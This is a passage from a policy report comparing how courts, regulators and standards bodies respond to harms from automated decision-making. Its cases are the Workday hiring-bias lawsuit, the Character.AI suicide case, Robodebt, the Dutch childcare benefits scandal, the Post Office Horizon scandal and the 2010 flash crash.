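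The EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, after 16 years, along with all the vehicle standards that depended on it (Johansson 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*). A coalition of 17 health and environmental groups sued six days later, and in June groups also accused the agency of not following adequate procedures (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). The appeals court had not ruled by 8 December. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the agency's latest repeal, of Biden-era rules, as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation completely, if the courts allow it.

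In April the court set dates only for preliminary motions (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects that the repeal's opponents want to delay the case until a new president can drop it in 2029. The opponents gave a different reason when they asked for a pause in July, saying the EPA had replaced part of its analysis between the proposal and the final rule, using data and methods it had not previously disclosed (motion quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). If the case reaches the Supreme Court, none of the five justices who made up the 2007 majority will hear it.

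### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software firm that later welcomed Colorado's first AI law, rather than the employers he had applied to. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

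His central claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. He doesn't have to prove intent, but he must identify the practice and show that it caused the disadvantage.

A long run of rejections is poor evidence of bias. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to plaintiffs' figures that Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. If every application had the same chance, someone who made 100 of them would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. If a million people each made 100 applications, about 380 would get no offers even without discrimination. Showing bias requires comparing large groups of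 applicants, and Workday and its customers hold the records. Plaintiffs can obtain those records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over evidence.

Mobley also had to explain why Workday was responsible, since it wasn't hiring for any of these jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* recounts. His second complaint added the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The EEOC supported both theories, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

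Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and she held that a company can become an agent when an employer gives it work that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Software that takes part in the decision might therefore make its seller an agent, while a spreadsheet that sorts people by a rule the employer chose would not.

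Lin tested this with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so unless the vendor is liable, nobody is. Lin also saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person who does the same work. She cited a 1982 case about a pension administrator whose mortality tables led to higher payments to men. The court in that case considered only which job the employer had handed over, not how the administrator did it.

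This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. It still bears directly on delegation to AI, because it means that employers and vendors can't avoid legal responsibility by passing a decision to software, but it doesn't discourage the delegation itself. If Workday's tools treated every group equally, employers could stop reading applications altogether and Mobley would have no claim.

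In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so notifying applicants might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin replied in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also held that applicants seeking only an order to stop the practice had to show that the software had made them compete on unequal terms and that they meant to apply again, but not that they would have got the job.

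The case has moved slowly since then. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers were defending themselves against Lin's accusation of unreasonable delays and looking for other firms to help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). In March Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact, although two appeals courts elsewhere had decided otherwise, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In June she let claims under California law proceed even for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first broad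 challenge to such software. Experts it cites say such suits may be rare because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group as well, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. (Lin had suggested in 2025 that the year an applicant graduated could stand in for age.)

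Workday also says applicants describe the same results at the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that didn't. That is the right comparison, but statements from people who chose to join a lawsuit can't show how often either group rejected older applicants. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

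### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts and legislatures responded much faster to a single death. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended chats that November. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms.

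States had already begun to legislate. In May 2025, New York passed a law on companion chatbots that requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are not talking to a human. California followed in October, less than a year after Garcia sued. Its law, SB 243, also requires operators to remind children to take breaks and lets people injured by a violation sue. Garcia had campaigned for it, though she was not the only influence. Another family had sued OpenAI in August over a teenager's death.

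Garcia could name the person who had died, and she had his conversations with the chatbot. Like a well-timed report, her lawsuit informed officials and the public on the same day, eight months after the death. Mobley has thousands of people on his side, but it is much harder for any of them to prove that the software kept them from getting a job. The speed of Garcia's route had drawbacks, though. The settlement left open whether the companies were liable, and the new laws deal with dangerous conversations rather than with how much people rely on AI.

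### California's privacy regulator

In November 2020 Californians voted for Proposition 24, a privacy measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency. It required the agency to write rules giving people access to information about businesses' automated decisions and a way to opt out of them. The agency could do this without waiting for a scandal or going back to the legislature. It had to estimate what the rules would cost, but not prove that automated decisions had hurt anybody.

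It still took almost five years. The agency published early drafts in 2023, began formal rulemaking in November 2024 and adopted the rules in July 2025. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They must tell people before using it to make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care, and explain on request how it reached a result. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies, such as when people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The agency can fine businesses that don't comply.

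The definition of human involvement is the most useful part of the rules for gradual harms. A business can avoid the rules by having a person make the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A caseworker who reads a summary and clicks "approve" would not meet this definition. The rules would not apply to the imaginary benefits agency anyway, because they cover businesses and not government.

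Lobbying narrowed the rules before the agency adopted them. An earlier draft also covered software that was a key factor in a person's decision, and delegation to software usually begins this way. Business groups objected to the cost, and Governor Newsom urged the agency to reconsider. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and then joined the agency's board, voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft went too far. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

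### Technical standards for the EU AI Act and for AI agents

Joint Technical Committee 21, set up in 2021 by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for much of the detail of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline, which contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties.

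Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has approved one and published a reference to it, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the act. Most suppliers will probably follow the standards, because otherwise they would have to persuade regulators some other way. A few sentences in a standard could therefore affect more software than many laws do. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which also vote on the drafts, and nobody has to show that a harm has occurred.

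A retired caseworker who joined the committee could propose that suppliers include an option to hide the software's recommendation on a sample of claims, so that staff have to decide those claims themselves. She couldn't make the benefits agency use that option, because the standards the Commission requested cover suppliers' duties, and the duty to assign competent staff belongs to the organisation using the system.

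The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance for the US government, has started work on AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing files. In January 2026 its AI centre asked the public how to guard against attackers who hijack agents and against agents that pursue the wrong goal unprompted. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST also published a paper on giving agents identities and permissions, so that an organisation can tell which agent took an action and who authorised it.

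The NIST work covers security and compatibility, but not whether people can still do the work without agents. Still, records of which decisions an agent made would supply something close to the indicator that Kulveit and colleagues wanted, the share of major decisions that AI makes. NIST can't order anyone to keep such records, but contracts and laws that refer to its guidance give it force. A Texas law, for example, gives companies a defence if they follow NIST's AI risk framework.

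### What each route requires

| | Who can start it | Evidence of harm | Time taken | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mobley, federal court** | Someone with a concrete injury | Plausible claims to begin, then statistics | Nearly four years, with no trial | Damages and an end to the practice |
| **Garcia, federal court** | The family of the person who died | A link between the product and the death | Under 15 months to a settlement | Damages, though a settlement replaced any order |
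| **California's privacy regulator** | The agency, and anyone may petition it for a rule | None, but it must estimate costs | Almost five years to adopt rules | Notices, explanations, opt-outs and fines |
| **EU standards committee** | The Commission, by making a request | None | More than two years after the request, and past its deadline | Nothing directly, but following a standard helps to prove compliance |
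| **NIST** | NIST itself or another part of government | None | Work on agent standards began in early 2026 | Nothing |

The routes that require the least evidence also have the least power to compel anyone. California's regulator is the partial exception, but its authority came from a public vote, so even this route depended on political attention at first.

### Whether these routes suit a diffuse harm

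Standing is a serious obstacle in federal courts. Massachusetts had standing partly because it was a state, and *Special Solicitude for State Standing* reads the ruling as relaxing the test for states. The Supreme Court has since been reluctant to apply that idea. In 2023 it held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge federal immigration enforcement. A claimant at the benefits agency could challenge the refusal of her own claim, but she would struggle to show that its caseworkers' loss of skill had injured her.

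Lin's ruling on unequal footing suggests a partial answer, which is that lawyers can sometimes restate a diffuse harm as an unfair process that each person has gone through. The claimant could argue that she was entitled to a decision from someone capable of making one, if local law gave her that right. A judge might then ask the agency to explain its refusal, and the agency would have to admit that nobody on its staff could explain it.

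Industry influence is a stronger objection to standards committees than to courts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the European committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Trade unions and consumer groups can take part through European associations, but those associations don't vote on the final text. Some of the imbalance is hard to avoid, because people who build these systems know how they work and their employers can pay for years of meetings. The imbalance matters most for a requirement such as maintaining human skills, which costs customers money and brings suppliers no sales. Companies also shaped the Californian rules, which the agency wrote in public, so greater openness would not remove their influence.

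How easily an administration can undo a gain depends on the form the gain took. The EEOC published guidance on checking AI hiring tools for disparate impact but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Neither step ended Mobley's case, because the statutes let private individuals sue. Lin even relied partly on the EEOC's long-standing view of the age discrimination law when she ruled for the plaintiffs in March 2026.

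The endangerment finding was harder to remove than the guidance. The EPA had to propose the repeal, take comments and publish its reasons, and opponents of the repeal are now challenging those reasons in court. A requirement that caseworkers decide some claims without AI would therefore be safer in a formal regulation than in guidance, and safer still if claimants could sue to enforce it.

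## Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits and the Post Office Horizon scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal are the closest precedents for harm from delegation to AI. In all three, officials trusted a computer system over the people whose money or honesty was in question. The damage built up one household at a time, with no single day of failure like the flash crash of 2010. Australians could always challenge a welfare debt, but this didn't protect them from Robodebt because the government avoided a binding ruling on the legality of its method for years.

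Most of the software was ordinary. Robodebt relied on simple division, and Horizon was an accounting system with bugs. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to choose whom to check, but the rule that ruined families was a legal one, applied by officials and judges.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the government used those reports to set each payment. The tax office knew only what they had earned over a longer period, usually a year. When the two records did not match, an officer would normally check payslips or ask the employer before deciding that the recipient owed money.

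From 2015 the Department of Human Services largely dropped that step. It divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and treated the average as real earnings unless the person could prove otherwise. The government expected to recover A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that opposed the scheme. After the online version launched in September 2016, the department's debt inquiries rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

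Suppose a student works for the first half of the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$300 a fortnight. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Her 13 fortnights on benefit | Using payslips | Using the average |
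|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| **Debt** | **A$0** | **A$4,550** |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but she gets a bill for A$4,550 unless she can find her old payslips. The department often added a 10% recovery fee. Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned A$600 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$150 of benefit for each fortnight she works, but if her income is averaged to A$300 a fortnight, she loses none. The method is reliable for people with steady pay, who are less likely to need benefits.

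Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Claimants struggled to be believed because the figures against them came from tax records, while their own evidence was often several years old. Some won anyway, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But each decision settled only one person's debt, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a court whose ruling could have applied to everyone. Heavy news coverage in early 2017 and an ombudsman's inquiry led the department to improve its letters to claimants but not to stop the scheme.

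Robodebt changed after Victoria Legal Aid took two test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department cancelled the first woman's debt before a judge could rule on it. In November it conceded that the debt in the other case was unlawful and stopped relying on income averages alone to calculate debts. According to the class action that followed, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million.

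Scott Morrison, the prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). A fuller inquiry required a change of government. After winning the 2022 election, Labor set up a royal commission, which heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which Albanese, the new prime minister, quoted (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

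### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state paid working parents a childcare allowance that could cover most of the cost. It paid in advance, and the tax authority checked the parents' paperwork later. If anything was missing, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €11,000, the state paid €10,000, and the parents had proof of payment for only €600 of the remaining €1,000. The authority would demand all €10,000 back, whereas reducing the allowance in proportion to the proven costs would mean a repayment of about €364.

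From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software that scored applications for the risk of error. The model was trained on earlier applications, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing what had produced the scores. Separately, fraud investigators stopped payments to all the clients of some childminding agencies because they suspected the agencies of fraud.

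News of organised benefit fraud in 2013 had made politicians impatient for results, and parents who protested looked like caught fraudsters. Many parents never learned which document was missing. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Going to court therefore usually confirmed the debt, which left the Dutch parents worse off in that respect than Robodebt's victims.

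A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the stopped payments in 2014. An adviser inside the authority warned in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly, and the national ombudsman called for compensation that August. From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, alongside two persistent members of parliament, made the affair a national story. A parliamentary inquiry described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned four weeks later. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and redress is costing several billion euros. Some families lost their homes. The authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care, though researchers disagree about how often the debts were the cause.

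### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local Post Office branches in Britain. Their contracts made them responsible for missing money. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and its bugs sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. In one branch in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 transfer of cash. She pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the accounts came out £24,000 short.

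The Post Office could investigate and prosecute its own subpostmasters. It told many who called its helpline that nobody else had the same problem. It also maintained for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could. In 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra, who was pregnant, for theft. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon's records but had not obtained what they needed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

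Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. It should have raised the question of whether something other than subpostmasters' honesty had changed, but the Post Office read the convictions as evidence that Horizon was catching thieves. Thousands more people used their own savings to cover false shortfalls. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

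Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, began complaining about Horizon in 2000. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, published the first detailed investigation in 2009. In 2019, Bates and 554 others won a High Court case establishing that Horizon had been unreliable, and a public inquiry was taking evidence by 2022. Most of the subpostmasters' convictions still stood when ITV broadcast the first episode of a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, on 1 January 2024. Nine days later, the prime minister promised a law to clear those convicted.

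The drama fits Kingdon's older idea of a symbol, though it is not a focusing event by Birkland's definition. It revealed little that the courts had not already found, but it changed the policy image for most viewers, from dishonest shopkeepers and a reliable computer to wrongly accused shopkeepers and a faulty one. It also aired in an election year, after a judge had settled the main facts. If it had aired in 2009, the Post Office could still have denied everything.

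### Compensation and punishment

All three governments accepted that they had to pay. Australia cancelled the averaged debts and refunded the money in 2020, and settled a class action for A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each recognised victim within days of the inquiry's report. Britain passed an act on 24 May 2024 that quashed most of the convictions without requiring each person to appeal. The act left out prosecutions brought by the benefits department, which pursued about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports frustration at how slowly the department is reviewing them.

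Getting the money has taken much longer. The High Court claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but after legal costs and payments to the firms that financed the case, they were left with about £12 million, or roughly £21,000 each. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the later schemes as slow and adversarial. By June 2025 these schemes had paid over £1 billion to more than 7,000 people, yet a year later a parliamentary committee was still urging ministers to clear the remaining claims in one scheme by the end of 2026. The committee also wanted Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

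Punishment has been lighter. Australia's public service commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state. Mark Rutte resigned as prime minister over the benefits scandal and won the next election two months later.

In Britain, regulators are still investigating lawyers who worked for the Post Office. One case, involving a former head of its legal department, went to a disciplinary body in 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, 2026). Other cases may fail because the body that regulates barristers can't compel people to hand over evidence. The government's advisers on Horizon compensation have warned that fixing this may take a new law (Rose, *Legal regulators'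 Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, 2026).

### Australia's missing framework and the Dutch register

The Australian royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. More than three years later, Australia has neither the framework nor a firm date for it. The government set aside over A$10 million for the framework and for reviving an independent council that reviews how officials make decisions (Brookes, *Robodebt ruins*). It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, but the framework was still under consideration in August 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government made the attorney-general responsible for developing one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

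Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating judgements that the law leaves to an official's discretion, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Chaney objects that new tools in aged care and disability support leave people little room to override the computer.

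The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) already tells officials preparing legislation that a system needs express authority in law before it can make an administrative decision. That should make another Robodebt harder to start quietly, though a single clause in a bill can supply the authority. At the imaginary benefits agency, where a caseworker approved every recommendation the software made, officials could argue that the software itself decided nothing and so needed no authority.

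In October 2026 the government announced that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to apply the law properly. It said it was making the necessary changes to the system and improving staff training. Critics quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) said the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

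The Netherlands chose transparency and opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. The register grew from 109 entries at its launch to 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). But the national audit office found that only 5% of high-risk systems were on it. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, raised this figure with the government, which had already told a lower house committee that it was encouraging public bodies to register their algorithms. The senators still thought the low share needed attention, and they doubted whether ordinary people would find the register.

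Dutch ministries later promised to list all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. According to a 2025 finance ministry letter posted on berthub.eu, the tax authority had no high-risk systems but had 84 other algorithms that significantly affected people, and it had dealt with 39 of them. The benefits office, which now handles the childcare allowance, was due to finish its entries in 2026, a year after the ministry's other branches. Parents could learn from a complete register that a risk model exists, which they didn't know in 2014, but the register would not oblige anyone to listen to them.

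### The English presumption about computers

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in an English court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The Post Office began installing Horizon across the country that same year. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so subpostmasters had to produce evidence of faults in a system whose records only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see.

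In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A year later it had not proposed a law. In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti moved to restore section 69, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a weaker version, which would have required proof of reliability only where someone could reasonably challenge the evidence. She withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

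Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for subpostmasters, gave the minister the benefit of the doubt but said in the Parallel Parliament transcript that the presumption would remain. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, took up computer evidence in May. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging "compliance with existing statutory conditions", which is a much smaller change than removing the presumption.

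The government has some reason to be cautious. Almost all criminal cases now involve computer evidence, and EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* points out that section 69 could now cover every text message and email. The Ministry of Justice also blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and it is partly right. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial, and a similar witness might well have satisfied section 69. But France, Germany and India all require more proof that digital evidence is reliable, according to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described, and their courts still function. A duty to give defendants the system's error records would probably have helped subpostmasters more than section 69, and it wouldn't require an expert to vouch for every text message.

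### Whether redress came faster than new rules

| | Australia | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Late 2014 | 2014 | 2000 |
| Decisive attention | November 2019 | December 2020 | January 2024 |
| Broad offer of redress | May 2020 | December 2020 | January 2024 |
| General rule on automated decisions or computer evidence | None; framework in development | Register from December 2022, far from complete | None; presumption remains |

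In all three countries, the government offered redress within about six months of decisive attention, but none has since passed a general law on what officials may delegate to a computer. This supports the claim that attention brings redress faster than it brings rules, but only for promises of redress. Many victims waited years to be paid, and the Dutch register opened while most parents were still waiting for a full settlement.

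Narrow fixes came even sooner. Australia stopped averaging income in the month it conceded the test case. The Dutch court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law before the inquiry began, and parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. These changes removed the rules that caused the harm but left agencies free to automate other decisions.

Two Australian bills show how much easier it is to legislate for a known group of victims than for general safeguards. Three days after Chaney introduced her safeguards bill, the government introduced a bill to smooth payments from the latest Robodebt settlement. It passed both houses within eight days (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). The comparison is uneven, since governments control the timetable, independents' bills rarely pass, and a framework for every agency is harder to write than an exemption for one group.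 Still, the group waiting for payment had lawyers, a court settlement and a known amount of money. Nobody could name the people a general framework would protect, and the departments that would have to comply with it are part of the government that has to propose it.

Australia did make one structural reform in October 2024, when it replaced its appeals tribunal with one that has a senior panel for cases raising wider problems, and restored its review council. Robodebt had lasted so long partly because claimants kept winning appeals without the scheme changing, and the reform addresses that. But it came nearly five years after the government conceded the test case, and it affects who can correct a bad decision more than who can make one.

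### What carries over to AI

The lesson that transfers most easily from these scandals is about how agencies treat people who object. An agency that assumes the software is right, asks claimants to disprove it and keeps the records to itself will repeat these scandals with any technology. A faulty formula can also harm more people than a mistaken officer can, because it affects everyone it is applied to rather than only the people whose files she handles. Each of them may think the problem is theirs alone.

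The errors were simpler than many AI errors would be. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that Robodebt's sum was wrong. A learned model may have no faulty line of code, and it can work as designed and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent and is right about 900. It may not have malfunctioned in any of the 1,000 cases, so a court can't determine whether the defendant is one of the 100 innocent people by presuming that the computer worked correctly. On the other hand, a good AI system would make fewer mistakes than Robodebt's income averaging did, and might have detected that a student's earnings stopped in June.

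Victims of all three scandals knew that something had happened to them. They had a letter, a sum they were told they owed and sometimes a criminal record, yet the scandals still took between five and 24 years to get decisive attention. A loss of skill among staff at a benefits agency would give the people affected no such notice. It would also be harder to undo than Robodebt's income averaging, which Australian officials could replace by going back to asking for payslips.

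## The 2010 flash crash and the Boeing 737 MAX

Robodebt and the other public-sector software scandals took years to get decisive attention, while the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, were world news the day they happened. These sudden failures show whether a sudden failure does more than a slow one to change what people hand over to machines.

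### How the flash crash fed on itself

That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, the trade publication FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion in share value, according to Reuters' *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge*, which identified the fund manager Waddell & Reed as a large seller.

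In 20 minutes, Waddell sold about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, which are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm left the sale of the 75,000 contracts to an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

The algorithm sold more when trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next. If the fast traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even though there were no new buyers.

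In about 15 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell another 1.7% in that time. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

The futures exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many market-makers, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. As each one withdrew, the next sale pushed the price down further, which gave others a reason to withdraw. Some shares sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

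### The dispute over the cause

The US regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their joint account on 1 October 2010. Its emphasis on Waddell's sale was controversial. The exchange's owner defended the sale as an ordinary hedge, and the selling algorithm aimed for 9% of trading volume, which left most of the volume to other traders.

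Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied trading records from the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argued that these firms were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders mattered is still disputed.

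### Halts, price bands and records

The SEC approved the first trading halts five weeks after the crash, before there was an agreed explanation for it. When the joint report came out, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said it reaffirmed the importance of steps already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski comment on flash crash report* (2010).

| Reform | Approved | In use from | What it does |
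|---|---|---|---|
| Halts for single shares | June 2010 | June 2010 | Pauses trading for five minutes if a share moves 10% within five minutes |
| Market access rule | November 2010 | July 2011 | Makes brokers check customers' orders against set limits before they reach an exchange |
| Price bands | May 2012 | April 2013 | Blocks trades too far from a share's recent average price, and replaced the single-share halts |
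| System rules | November 2014 | November 2015 | Makes exchanges test their systems, plan for breakdowns and report them |
| Consolidated audit trail | July 2012 | June 2020 | Records orders and trades across US share and options markets |

Only the market access rule directly limits automated trading, by stopping a customer's program from sending unchecked orders. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the crash. The halts and price bands contain a failure after it starts. The system rules mainly cover exchanges, not the firms whose algorithms trade on them, and the audit trail helps investigators afterwards.

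The most direct attempt to regulate the algorithms came in 2015, when the CFTC proposed requiring some automated trading firms to register and keep their source code available for inspection. The industry objected, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan and adopted general principles for exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to cite the flash crash as a case where regulators corrected a problem that the market did not. But none of these rules limits how much trading people may leave to software.

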